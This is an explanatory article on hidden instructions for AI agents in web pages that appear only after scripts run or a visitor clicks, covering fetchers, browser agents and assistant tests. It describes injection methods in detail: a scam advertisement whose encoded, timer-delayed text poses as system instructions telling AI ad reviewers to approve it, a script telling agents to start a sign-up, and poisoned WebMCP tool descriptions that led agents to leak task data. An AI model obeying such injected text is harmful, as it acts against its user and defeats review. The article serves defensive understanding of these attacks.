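# Hidden instructions for AI agents in web content that appears only after scripts run or a visitor acts

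## How one web page becomes different texts for different readers

Indirect prompt injection is the practice of placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system may follow them instead of the user's. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to compare three hotels, and one hotel's web page contains a sentence telling AI systems to rank that hotel above the others. The traveller may never see the sentence, but the language model receives it along with the room prices and may act on it. The attack is called indirect because the instruction comes from material the assistant fetched, rather than from the person typing to the model, as in direct prompt injection.

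Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attribute the weakness to how developers build these systems. Many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party text in a single natural-language input, and no mechanism reliably marks where one ends and the other begins. The possible damage grows with what the system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions may give a slanted answer, while an agent that can move between pages and use tools may do something its user never wanted or pass on private information.

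A program that downloads a web page, a browser that runs its scripts and a person who looks without clicking can each find different text at the same address. Most of these differences are harmless, such as when menus fold away or shops load customer reviews after the rest of the page. But if an instruction appears in only some versions of the page, an AI system can read it while its user or a security scanner sees something else.

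### From request to reading

A visit starts when a client, which is a browser or other program that requests pages, sends a request to a server. The request includes a few lines about the client, including the User-Agent string, in which the client identifies itself. The server responds with headers and a body. The headers are short machine-readable lines that a browser does not display. The body is usually HTML, the markup language of web pages, and the HTML as sent by the server is called the initial HTML. Servers often generate it separately for each request, so two visitors may receive different initial HTML.

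A browser turns the initial HTML into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a live tree of the page's elements and their text. It also runs the page's scripts, which are JavaScript programs. A script can add, rewrite, or delete a paragraph in the tree, or request more material from the server and insert it. Some sites send almost no text in the initial HTML and build nearly everything this way. Scripts can keep running as long as the page stays open, so the page's text depends on when someone reads it. To check whether the instructions they had found in web pages were visible to people, Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a browser and gave its scripts 30 seconds to run before looking. A program that read the page after one second might have recorded different text.

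The text on the screen can also differ from the text in the DOM. According to the CSS Working Group, which writes the standards for the web's styling language, the browser applies the page's style rules to the DOM to generate an intermediate structure called the box tree, made of boxes and runs of text. It then draws those. An element with the style `display: none` generates no boxes or text, and neither does anything inside it. The style `visibility: hidden` keeps the box and its space but makes it invisible. In both cases the words remain in the DOM, where a program can read them. Developers' comments in the source also stay in the DOM but never enter the box tree.

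Browsers hide some page content by default. WHATWG (2025), which maintains the HTML Standard, expects them to hide script code, templates, unopened dialog boxes, and any element with the `hidden` attribute (unless the page's own styles override it). It also expects browsers with scripting switched on to hide `noscript` elements, which contain fallback text for visitors whose software doesn't run scripts. HTML has thus long had an official way to give these visitors text that others do not see, and web developers use it for harmless notices.

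An AI system adds one more step by giving its model a page representation, a form of the page that the system's developers have chosen. Khodayari and colleagues worked with four representations. The plain text version has the HTML tags stripped out. The HTML version keeps tags, scripts and comments, and the raw response adds the headers. The fourth is a structured snapshot of the page as the browser rendered it.

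Developers have practical reasons not to pass on everything in a page. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) draws on a year of running such an agent on real tasks. It describes a form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in a snapshot based on the accessibility tree. This tree is a simplified structure that browsers keep for screen readers, with each element's role, label and description. However, a snapshot may list an open dialog and the page behind it without showing which covers which. Some sites also put a tooltip's text at the end of the page, with nothing to link it to the button it explains.

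Other agents work from screenshots, either alone or together with snapshots. A screenshot captures content that the tree lacks, such as text drawn on an HTML canvas. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their content this way, and Vardanyan notes that a canvas exposes no individual elements to the DOM or to accessibility software. A person can therefore see words on the page that are missing from every text-based representation of it.

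Readers leave this sequence at different points:

- A fetcher, a program that downloads pages for an AI system and usually runs no scripts, stops at the initial HTML. Whether a given assistant relies on one is a decision its developers make.
- A headless browser, which is a real browser that software runs without a visible window, goes through the whole sequence up to the drawn page. Its operator then decides whether to extract the DOM text, the displayed text or a picture.
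- A browser agent, an AI system that reads and acts on pages through a full browser, hands a representation to a model, which may decide to click something. The page changes and the agent reads it again.
- A person stops at the displayed page, and can click too.

### Three gates

Here, a gate is a condition that determines whether a particular visitor gets a particular piece of text. Three gates are relevant.

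The text a visitor gets from a web page can depend on whether the visitor's software runs JavaScript. A browser runs the page's scripts and shows any text they add, called script-rendered text, but an ordinary fetcher doesn't run them and misses that text. Scripts can also remove text that the server sent, in which case the fetcher gets text that the browser doesn't show.

Interaction-gated text is text that a person sees only after an action such as a click, hover or scroll. Collapsed answers in a list of frequently asked questions are a familiar example.

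The recognition gate depends on who the visitor appears to be. A server, or a script on the page, uses signals such as the User-Agent string to guess that a visitor is automated, and the site then shows that visitor different content. Showing an AI agent different content from what a person would get at the same address is called agent-targeted cloaking. If the server makes the guess, the initial HTML already differs, so even a fetcher that runs no scripts gets the special version. A script can sort only the visitors that run it. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show its instructions only to chosen agents, so researchers using an archive made by a conventional crawler would find only the harmless page.

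A site can combine several conditions for showing text. For example, a script might wait for a click, examine the browser, and only then write a sentence into the page.

The interaction gate covers two different situations. In one, the text is already in the DOM and a click only reveals it. The CSS Working Group gives the example of a film spoiler that is in the page's source in full, but that a style rule keeps invisible until a click switches the rule. HTML's collapsible section, the `details` element, works similarly. According to WHATWG's *Interactive elements*, a browser shows only the section's summary line until the section has an `open` attribute, although the rest of the text is already in the markup. Arhar (2021), in *Implement auto-expanding details*, described a change to the standard that opens a closed section without a click when a person searches the page for a word inside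 it or follows a link that points there.

In the other situation, the page does not contain the text until the visitor clicks the button. The click runs a script that either requests the text from the server or generates it in the browser.

Text that is already in the DOM but hidden in a closed section can reach an AI system before it reaches the user, because a program that reads the whole DOM gets the text immediately, while a person has to open the section. A scanner that reads the whole DOM also finds it. Text that is created only when a visitor clicks a button is not in the DOM until then. A scanner can load the page, run every script and read the entire DOM without finding this text, and an agent that clicks the button during its task will then receive it. To catch this second kind of text, the scanner has to take the same actions as the agent.

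### Six words on one page

For example, the home page of a village library might contain six harmless marker words.

- MAPLE is in an ordinary paragraph in the initial HTML.
- CEDAR is in a paragraph that a script builds as the page loads.
- WILLOW is inside a collapsed `details` section in the initial HTML.
- BIRCH is in a tooltip on a link, which the author wrote using HTML's `title` attribute.
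- ASPEN is in a panel whose text the browser requests from the server only when someone clicks a button.
- ROWAN is in a paragraph of the initial HTML that a script deletes on load, as sites do with a "please wait" notice.

Some assumptions keep the example simple. The server sends every visitor the same files, so the recognition gate has no effect. The scripts are in separate files, which the fetcher does not download. If they were written into the page itself, CEDAR might appear in the initial HTML as program code. Every reader except the fetcher views the page after the scripts have finished. The page fits on one screen, in ordinary dark type on a light background.

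| Marker | Fetcher | Reader of all DOM text | Reader of displayed text only | Screenshot | Person who does not click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE (initial HTML) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CEDAR (script-built paragraph) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| WILLOW (collapsed section) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| BIRCH (hover tooltip) | only if it keeps the HTML tags | no | no | no | only on hovering |
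| ASPEN (panel loaded on click) | no | no | no | no | no |
| ROWAN (deleted on load) | yes | no | no | no | no |

The table is derived from the HTML and CSS standards, not from testing, and a particular browser or AI product may behave differently.

The two middle columns correspond to two properties that browsers offer to programs. `textContent` returns all the text in a part of the DOM, whatever its appearance. `innerText` takes appearance into account and, according to MDN's *HTMLElement*, a reference page for web developers, approximates what a person would get by highlighting the content and copying it. The table assumes that each reader applies its property to the whole page. A program that applies `innerText` to each element separately can pick up hidden words that the same property, used once on the whole page, would omit. This is because `innerText` leaves out any children that the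 browser is not rendering when it is applied to a displayed element, but returns all the text inside an unrendered element when applied to that element directly. WHATWG's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents* acknowledges that this can surprise people.

While the section containing WILLOW is closed, WHATWG has the browser skip its contents by giving them the style `content-visibility: hidden`. Under W3C's *CSS Containment Module Level 2*, the browser must leave contents skipped this way out of both `innerText` and the accessibility tree. An agent that works from accessibility snapshots should therefore miss WILLOW, just as the person does. Browser makers adopt such rules one at a time. Buis (2022) proposed the `innerText` rule for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, in *Make innerText take content-visibility: hidden into account*, and WebKit adopted it that December. The fetcher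 has WILLOW because the word is in the source, but if it strips the tags, it also discards the only sign that the section was closed.

Which readers get BIRCH depends on how the page's author made the tooltip. The value of a `title` attribute is part of the tag, not the element's text, so both DOM properties omit it and a fetcher that strips tags discards it. An accessibility snapshot could include it as the link's description. People may miss it even when software reads it, since many browsers show such a tooltip only to someone with a mouse. WHATWG discourages relying on the attribute because this excludes keyboard-only users and anyone on a phone or tablet. If the author had instead written the tooltip as a hidden element that a style rule reveals on hover, BIRCH would be ordinary DOM text, and its row would look like WILLOW's, except that the person could reveal it by hovering.

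Only MAPLE is certain to reach all five readers. The fetcher collects up to four of the six words, and the reader of all DOM text gets three. A person whose pointer doesn't cross the link gets two, only one of which the fetcher also collects. ROWAN is probably the most awkward case for a user who wants to check what an assistant has read. It is in the page source, but the user won't find it by searching the page in a browser or even by inspecting the live DOM.

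The last three columns agree closely because this page is plain. WHATWG counts an element as rendered even when it is off-screen, so a word far below the visible area, or off to one side, is part of the displayed text but does not appear in a screenshot of the window. White type on a white background is also part of the displayed text but cannot be seen in a screenshot. The `innerText` rules depend on whether an element has a box and is set to visible, and do not test colour or contrast. Displayed text, as the standards define it, can therefore include words that a person cannot read. Khodayari and colleagues had to add tests to their own visibility check for tiny type, weak contrast, clipped elements and text covered by something else.

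The table's entries change when a visitor acts on the page. Pressing the library's button adds ASPEN to the DOM, after which it appears in all DOM text, the displayed text and the screenshot. Opening the collapsed section adds WILLOW to the displayed text. A browser agent therefore has no fixed column, because what it reads depends on what it does. An agent that pressed the button while looking for the opening hours has read ASPEN, but another run of the same agent that found the hours elsewhere has not.

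## Assistants that read pages without running their scripts

The library example assumed that the fetcher ran no scripts. AI companies publish little about how their assistants read web pages, but a site's owner can find out how an assistant reads the site's pages because web servers can log every file that a visitor requests.

### Twelve assistants and a decoy number

In 2026 Andre Alpar and his team tested twelve assistants this way and published the results in Search Engine World as *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* A client whose website used scripts to insert product descriptions and prices wanted to know whether ChatGPT or Gemini could read them.

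The testers built a page whose initial HTML contained a false "internal reference number". A script in a separate file requested the real number from a second address on the server and replaced the false one with it. Because the script's code did not contain the real number, a program that read both files as text would find only the false one.

The testers gave each assistant its own unguessable address for the page, which no other page linked to, so they could match every request in the log to one assistant. They pasted the address into the chat by hand and asked for a summary and the reference number. Each page also contained a unique string that an assistant could repeat only if it had fetched the page.

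| Assistant | Requested the script file | Requested the second address | Number in its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity | no | no | decoy |
| Microsoft Copilot | yes | no | decoy |
| Grok | yes | yes, from one machine | decoy |
| DeepSeek, ERNIE, Kimi, Qwen, Mistral | yes | yes | real |

All seven American assistants reported the decoy, while the four Chinese assistants and the European one, Mistral, reported the real number. The testers had not expected this split. They had first predicted that Gemini, because it is a Google product, would run the script, and later that no assistant would.

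Copilot and Grok got further with the page's script than the other American products. Copilot obtained the page through Diffbot, a web-scraping company, which downloaded the script file but never ran it. Grok's requests came from machines around the world, and one machine ran the script and requested the second address. Grok's answer still contained the decoy, so a request in the log does not prove that the model received the result. Perplexity displayed a message in its chat window that it could not access the page, although its fetcher had already downloaded it.

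The test used one site and one prompt per assistant, at one moment, so an assistant that did not request the second address might still run a page's scripts under other conditions. The positive results are stronger, because a single request to that address is enough to show that a product can run scripts. The results apply only to pages that a user asks an assistant to open, not to the separate crawlers that collect pages in the background for search indexes and model training.

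### Repeated tests of three fetch tools

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, ran a more controlled test as part of a larger study between September and November 2026. They used the programming interfaces (APIs) through which developers buy access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok. Their test page contained five codes that a model could not guess. The first was always in an ordinary paragraph, to confirm that the fetcher had read the page. The researchers placed the other four differently in each of five versions:

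- in ordinary paragraphs, like the first code
- scrambled inside a script in the page, which unscrambled and displayed them when it ran
- scrambled in the same way, but in a separate script file
- in readable form inside a data block, which a script copied into the page
- in readable form inside a block of JSON-LD, a format that describes a page to search engines and that browsers do not display.

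A headless browser displayed all five codes in every version except the last. The three fetch tools returned all five codes from the version with ordinary paragraphs, but only the first code from the other four versions. The researchers repeated the test three times with new pages and got the same result. No tool requested the separate script file, not even xAI's, which requested the page five to seven times per question and identified itself as an ordinary browser each time. A browser's name in the User-Agent string is therefore poor evidence that a visitor will run scripts.

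The data block and JSON-LD results add evidence that the decoy test could not provide, because the fetchers could read those codes in the initial HTML without running anything. Chen and colleagues infer that the tools delete everything inside script tags before passing the page to the model, as programs that convert HTML to text commonly do. They could see only the requests and the answers, so they could not confirm this directly.

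Their summary that no service reads JavaScript-only content is broader than this test, which covered only three American companies' APIs. The test doesn't conflict with the positive results for Mistral and the Chinese assistants, because it didn't include them. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the two tests agree about the answers users get, even though one used chat apps and the other APIs.

Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a long programming tutorial that kept its instructions for each language in tabs that a script built. Claude's fetch tool returned only the title, a notice and the placeholder text of a dropdown menu. The testers learned this by asking Claude what it had received, which is a weaker method than planting codes. For example, Claude put the length of another page at about 14,000 characters when it was 25,925.

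### What has changed since 2024

The best-known earlier evidence comes from server logs, reported in *The Rise of the AI Crawler*, which the web hosting company Vercel and the search consultancy MERJ published in December 2024. They studied several months of traffic across Vercel's network and checked the results on two job sites built with different software. OpenAI's GPTBot alone made 569 million requests in a month.

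None of the crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance or Perplexity rendered pages, which means running their scripts and reading the result. Gemini, which used the system behind Google's search crawler, and Apple's browser-based crawler did render pages. ChatGPT's and Claude's crawlers downloaded script files without running them, and these files made up 11.50% and 23.84% of their requests, respectively. Vercel suggested that the companies were collecting the files as text, probably to train models.

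Gabe followed this up in *AI Search and JavaScript Rendering* by asking ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude to quote from pages on a site built entirely by scripts. All three failed, though they could quote from ordinary pages he used for comparison. His evidence rests on the chatbots' own reports. Perplexity sometimes blamed an "Access Denied" error, although the site was not blocking AI crawlers. Such explanations deserve little weight, given Perplexity's mistaken report in the decoy test.

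A probe from April 2026 suggests that background crawlers have changed little. Genbox's *Experiment* used a page with four hidden signals. Two were images, one in the HTML and one in the style rules, that a crawler could request without running scripts. The other two were requests made by scripts. Google's search crawler made both script requests. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Meta's crawler loaded only the HTML image, while GPTBot loaded both images but ran no scripts. Genbox concluded that GPTBot is a headless browser with JavaScript switched off, but a simpler program that looks for image addresses in style rules could make the same requests. The probe covered one small site, and Perplexity's crawler never visited it.

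In 2024, Vercel saw OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers download script files, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Alpar's team saw the companies' live fetchers do so. The results probably differ because Vercel counted background crawlers together with live fetchers. Vercel also expected that AI systems might still read data included in the initial HTML, such as JSON, but the test with data blocks now suggests that live fetchers do not.

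Vercel's study did not report on DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, ERNIE or Mistral, all of which ran the script in the decoy test. Several companies have released browser agents since the study, so a company whose fetcher ignores scripts may sell another product that runs them.

### What the companies document

Anthropic gives the clearest answer in its developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, which warns that the tool "does not support websites dynamically rendered with JavaScript". An August 2026 edition covering a newer version of the tool still includes the warning. The guide covers the API, but Willison (2025) found that the consumer Claude app also has a tool called `web_fetch` when web search is on. This limit is consistent with Claude reporting the decoy.

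OpenAI describes four programs that visit websites on its behalf, including GPTBot for training data and ChatGPT-User for pages opened at a user's request, but does not state whether any of them runs scripts. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI warns that JavaScript challenges, which some sites use to test whether a visitor is human, may block its crawlers. This could be because the crawlers run no scripts, but such challenges can also stop automated browsers that do. The *Perplexity-User* entry in Can AI See It, a third-party catalogue, lists JavaScript rendering among the things Perplexity has not officially documented about its live fetcher.

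Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's AI Crawler For Gemini, Google-Extended, Does Render JavaScript* (2025) reported an interview in which Martin Splitt of Google said that Gemini and the search crawler share one rendering service. Yet Gemini reported the decoy. Google's *URL context*, the guide to the tool the Gemini API uses to open web addresses, suggests how both could be true. The tool first looks for the page in an internal index and requests it live only if it isn't there. The decoy page was new and nothing linked to it, so Google's index would not have contained it. If the live request returns only the initial HTML, Gemini could read script-rendered text on an indexed page and miss it on a new one. This is an inference, because the guide does not specify whether the live request runs scripts, and the Gemini app may not work like the API.

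### A fetcher for one request and a browser for the next

Speed is a good reason for a product to read pages in more than one way. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested thousands of pages with both a simple fetcher and a headless browser. The median visit took 1.6 seconds with the fetcher and 19.7 with the browser. According to a language model's labels, the fetcher's result was unusable for 11.4% of the pages whose main content the browser obtained. One cause was that the fetcher didn't run scripts, but some sites had blocked it with a bot check. A developer who wants quick answers might try the fetcher first and open a browser only when the result looks incomplete.

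A product can also use different readers for different tasks. ChatGPT-User fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and it ran no scripts in the tests above. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on websites for the user. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, the agent uses ARIA tags, the labels and roles that also support screen readers, to help interpret pages in the company's Atlas browser. Google makes a similar division. Its *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the company added a separate User-Agent, Google-Agent, for agents that navigate websites and perform actions at a user's request.

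Suppose the traveller from the earlier example asks ChatGPT to summarise a hotel's page and later has ChatGPT agent book a room there. If a script builds one paragraph of the page, ChatGPT will probably summarise a version without that paragraph, but the agent can read it while booking. A harmless summary therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the same text, even though the traveller used the same product on the same page.

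*Web fetch*, a guide to the page-reading command in Google's Gemini CLI (a program for using Gemini from a text terminal), describes a fallback for when the Gemini API's URL context feature is unavailable. The command then uses the user's own computer to download the page's raw HTML, which may lack script-rendered content.

A tool's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it runs scripts either. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a tool called `fetch_url`. The first version made simple requests and failed on documentation sites that use scripts to build their pages, and the developers then switched to a browser engine. The name still suggests simple requests, but the tool now reads what a browser reads. Other agents use a browser from the start. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source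 agent that can control the user's own copy of Chrome.

### What this means for hidden instructions

The fetch tools that Chen and colleagues tested would miss an instruction that a script writes into a page, apparently even when the wording is readable inside a script tag. This protection is accidental, since the same tools also miss prices and tutorials, and it disappears when the product opens the page in a browser. A security scanner that works like a fetch tool would miss the same instruction, so it can pass a page as clean even though a browser agent may later read an instruction there. This could happen with the scam page described in the next section, whose instructions were in a script file.

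Assistants that do not run scripts can read text that a script would have removed from the page. The decoy test is direct evidence of this, since seven assistants gave their users a number that a person with an ordinary browser would not have found on the finished page. An instruction in the same position would also have reached those assistants. The test does not show whether the models would have followed it, because the testers had asked for the number.

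Comparisons between fetchers and browsers can miss text that a page's scripts remove. Among pages where both of his programs obtained content, Zhang found that the fetcher's text contained a median of 98.5% of the sentences and figures in the browser's version. A sentence that appeared only in the fetcher's version would not have lowered this score, so even a page that scored 100% could contain text that its scripts remove. Finding such text requires checking for sentences in the fetcher's version that are missing from the browser's, and many of these would be harmless loading messages and placeholders.

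The fallback text in a `noscript` element can also reach a fetcher without reaching the user. The model receives this text if the fetcher strips only the tags when converting the page, but not if it discards the whole element. Neither the decoy test nor the test with five codes used a `noscript` element, so they don't show which assistants read the fallback text.

Someone inspecting a page can find fallback text more easily than removed text. When scripting is on, a browser keeps the contents of a `noscript` element in the DOM as plain text, so a program that reads all the text in the DOM will find them, but one that searches for a paragraph or link inside the element will not. Removed text, like ROWAN in the library example, is only in the initial HTML.

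Gabe advises site owners to view their pages with JavaScript switched off in their browser. A user who doubts an assistant's answer can do the same. This shows fallback text and anything scripts would have removed, but not text the site sends only to AI agents or the page an agent receives when a site blocks it.

The assistant may also have read an older copy of the page. Chen and colleagues found that the fetch tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stored pages and reused them to answer other customers' questions. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new version about 30 minutes later, while Anthropic's and xAI's could remain out of date for a day or more. An assistant may therefore still receive an instruction that the site's owner has deleted from both the live page and its source. Anthropic's API reports when it retrieved a page and lets developers request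 a fresh copy. The researchers found neither feature for OpenAI or xAI, and none of the three companies showed the retrieval time to the person reading the answer.

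## A scam advertisement that assembled its instructions in the browser

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described a scam page with hidden text aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had first reported the page in December 2025. Some of the hidden text was in the initial HTML, and scripts assembled further copies after the page opened in a browser.

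The page, on a site called reviewerpress, advertised military glasses with a fake special discount and made-up reader comments. A visitor who clicked the discount button got a "Buy Now" button that led to another site. An automated reviewer that never clicked might therefore have missed where the sale took place, although Unit 42 does not report whether the second site's address was already in the page's source.

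The scammers wrote the hidden text for an AI reviewer that would otherwise reject the advertisement. They framed it as new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, and repeated the verdict they wanted.

### Twenty-four attempts

Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, and the attackers had labelled their methods in the code. In many attempts the text was in the HTML from the start, and only its styling hid it. The attackers shrank it to zero size, made it transparent, matched its colour to the background or moved it out of view. They also placed copies in HTML attributes and inside an SVG image, a picture format written as text. In other attempts they disguised the wording itself, for example with invisible characters or translations.

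According to Unit 42, the attackers repeated the message so that it could get through even if security tools caught most of the copies. Hiding the copies in different ways can also help the message reach programs that read the page in different forms. For example, a program that strips HTML tags discards an instruction in an attribute but keeps one in transparent text. Such repetition was unusual, since 75.8% of the pages on which Unit 42 detected injections had only one.

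### What the scripts did

The attackers stored some of the text in Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Any program can reverse Base64 because it is not encryption, but a scanner that searches the page source for suspicious phrases finds only a meaningless string. Decoding every such string would reveal the message, but the scanner would also have to decode the many harmless ones that sites use for small images and fonts.

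Unit 42's excerpts from the page's HTML include the scripts, so the encoded text was apparently in the initial HTML. A model given the raw source might have decoded the text without running the scripts, because language models can often read Base64. The fetch tools that Chen and colleagues tested would probably not have passed the text to a model, since they seem to delete everything inside script tags.

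After decoding the text, the script put it in new DOM elements that were off-screen and invisible. A check of the initial HTML won't find these elements because they don't exist yet, and they can't be seen on the page or in a screenshot. A program that reads all the text in the DOM will still receive the hidden text. A program that reads only displayed text will receive it too, unless the attackers used a style such as `visibility: hidden`. Agents that work from accessibility snapshots could also receive off-screen text, because web developers often put text meant only for screen readers there.

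The attackers also used timers to delay the decoding, which Unit 42 says lets initial scans finish first. It does not give the length of the delay. Even a scanner that runs every script will miss the text if it leaves before the timer ends. The 30 seconds that Khodayari and colleagues allowed would be enough only for a shorter timer. An agent that stays longer to scroll or fill in a form could still read the text.

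A delay was risky for these scammers because their target was also an automated checker, which might read the page once and move on. The timer had to run longer than the security scan but end before the checker left, and the scammers may not have known how long the scan or the visit would last. Some attacks avoid this guesswork by changing the page in response to an agent's actions, but Unit 42 describes only timers here.

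The attackers also drew text on a canvas, which keeps the words out of the DOM's text. Unit 42 suggests that some AI scrapers could still extract them through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of words into text, or through accessibility features, but it doesn't name any that do.

Both routes seem likely to work only in limited cases. OCR on a screenshot works only if the canvas is in view, and a person could then see the words too, unless they were tiny or faint. A program could copy the picture out of a hidden canvas, but an ordinary page reader is unlikely to do so. The accessibility route would work only if the attackers had supplied a text version.

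These methods did little to hide the page as a whole, because the initial HTML already contained similar instructions concealed with simple styling. A scanner could have flagged the page from those without running a script. A page that used only the delayed, encoded copies would have been much harder to find. The case is good evidence that scammers know these techniques but weaker evidence that the techniques defeat scanners, particularly because Unit 42 does not report which of the 24 attempts led to the detection.

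Unit 42 had already studied phishing pages that assemble their code at run time. It recommended analysing that code's behaviour inside the browser, a kind of protection that its parent company sells. The same approach would catch an instruction when a script writes it into the page, however the attackers had stored it.

### No confirmed success

Unit 42 writes that it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed advertisement checker, although it describes this case in a heading as the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. It does not name a platform that received the advertisement or an AI reviewer that read the page.

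The scammers' intention is clear from what they wrote and how often they hid it, but it is unknown whether any reviewer obeyed. Even proof that the advertisement had run on a major platform would not show that one did, because human and automated reviewers can miss scams that contain no hidden text.

### An instruction in a site's JavaScript

Unit 42 found its other example of script-delivered text in a JavaScript file on a website for LLM7.io, a service that gives developers access to language models from several companies. The file contained an instruction for an AI agent to send the user to a subscription page and start a sign-in with a Google account. The purpose is less obvious in this case. Unit 42 classifies it as an attempted unauthorised transaction, in which the agent signs the user up for a paid "Pro" plan without real consent, but the steps described stop at the sign-in and do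 not include a payment.

The instruction may have been ordinary sales copy. Unit 42 describes its screenshot as showing the instruction at the end of a block of data about the Pro plan, after the plan's request limits, speed and features. Sites often keep pricing table contents in this form. The file's name also follows the pattern that Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, uses for a home page's code.

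The service's public code repository, *LLM7.io Landing Page*, describes a working product and sends users to the same address for access tokens. The instruction therefore pointed to the service's own sign-up page, and whoever wrote it may have wanted customers to see it or paste it into an assistant. But the copy that Unit 42 found was on a hosting service where anyone can claim an unused name, and Unit 42 does not establish who ran that copy.

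Unit 42 published pictures of several other pages as visitors would see them, but not of this one, so its article doesn't show whether visitors could see the text. The instruction could still be harmful if they could, since an agent asked to compare several services should not start a subscription because one service's page includes an instruction to do so. Text addressed to AI agents is not always an attack, though. Unit 42's article opens with a visible note directing agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

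If the site's script displays the text, a browser agent will read it along with the prices. A fetcher that ignores separate script files will miss the copy in this file, but it could still find the same words in the initial HTML, because Next.js can generate a page's HTML on the server before a browser runs the code. Unit 42 labels the delivery method "dynamic execution", which fits where the team found the text, but the text may also have reached visitors another way.

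AI systems that receive the file as program code, such as coding assistants and automated security auditors, would read the instruction even if no browser ever displayed it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the internet infrastructure company found live scripts with comments written to persuade AI auditors that the code was safe.

### How common is run-time assembly?

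Unit 42's figures suggest that scripts deliver only a small share of the injections it detects. The chart of delivery methods has these slices:

| Delivery method | Share |
|---|---|
| Visible plain text | 37.8% |
| HTML attributes | 19.8% (text) or 18.6% (chart description) |
| Styles that stop the browser displaying an element | 16.9% |
| Text or container shrunk to nothing | 6.5% |
| Text in the background colour | 4.9% |
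| Text positioned off-screen | 3.5% |
| Others | 10.6% |

The article's text gives 19.8% for HTML attributes, but the written description of its chart gives 18.6%. The text is probably right, because the slices add up to exactly 100% with 19.8% and to 98.8% with 18.6%. For injections that tried to get past AI content moderation, the category that includes the reviewerpress page, the text gives 9.5% and the chart description 5.5%. The higher figure again fits better, although it brings that chart's total only to 99.5%.

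Unit 42's breakdown has no separate category for run-time assembly. If Unit 42 counted it as a distinct method, it falls under "Others" and accounts for at most 10.6% of the total. That category must also cover transparent text and text inside SVG images. Unit 42 does not explain how it classified text hidden by two methods at once, such as an off-screen paragraph inserted by a script.

Unit 42 does not give the total number of pages behind these percentages or describe how its systems load a page. A detector that relies mainly on the initial HTML, or a search of archived page sources, would find few script-built instructions even if they were common. Such instructions make up at most 10.6% of what Unit 42 found, but their share of what exists could be higher.

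### Who can write to the page

The scammers presumably controlled the whole reviewerpress site, including its scripts. This is normal in advertising review, where the advertiser often supplies the page that the reviewer reads. A legitimate site can also contain instructions that its owner never wrote.

Many sites run code from other companies to measure traffic, show advertisements or test different versions of a headline. cside's *How Compromised Third-Party Scripts Can Prompt-Inject AI Agents* (2026) points out that browsers give this code the same access to the DOM as the site's own code. An attacker who took over one supplier could add an instruction to every page that loads the supplier's script. The script could download the instruction only when a visitor looked automated, so the site's own files would not contain it, even in encoded form.

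A common safeguard, Content Security Policy, lets a site list the sources it accepts code from. It does not check what the accepted code does, so it would not stop a trusted supplier's script that an attacker had changed. cside, which sells software that monitors such scripts, reports no actual attack on an AI agent by this route. It bases its argument on what browsers allow and on older scams in which scripts showed different content to different visitors.

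The way a site loads an advertisement determines how much of the page the advertisement can change. Sites often put advertisements in a cross-origin iframe, a separate page from another site that appears inside the main one. Scripts in the frame can write anything inside it, but the browser prevents them from changing the page around it. An agent that reads frames may still receive what they write. If the site runs the advertising company's code directly in its own page, that code can change the whole page.

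People can also supply script-loaded text without controlling any script. For example, a customer can write a product review that the site's own script loads into the page.

### Tool descriptions that never appear on the page

WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, gives scripts another way to send text to agents. It lets a page offer "tools", JavaScript functions for tasks such as searching or checking out, each with a name and a plain-language description. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. But Chrome for Developers (2026) offers websites a trial from Chrome 149 onwards. Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. At least one browser maker opposes the current design,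 according to Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*.

When a script registers a tool, the agent receives the tool's description, which does not appear on the screen or in the DOM's text. A scanner that compares the initial HTML, the DOM and a screenshot could therefore miss an instruction in the description. In separate security guidance, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that tool names, parameters and descriptions can all contain hidden instructions. Chrome blocks cross-origin iframes from registering tools by default, but this does not restrict third-party scripts running in the page itself.

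Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested such a script, which added a tool described as a required step in the user's task. The agent called the tool and sent it data from the task in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. No model called a tool with a neutral name and description. The agents still finished the original task in 81% of the attacked runs, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong. The researchers used a JavaScript substitute for WebMCP, and Chrome's built-in version may behave differently.

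Limiting the data that third-party tools could receive stopped every leak in that experiment, although the agents still called the added tool in most attempts. Lee and colleagues' *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) used a second model that could not use tools to inspect tool descriptions and results before they reached the agent. It blocked all 80 instructions in tool descriptions. Two of the 80 instructions in tool results succeeded because the agent had called the tools, based on their names, before the inspection finished.

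## A Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag and the Comet browser

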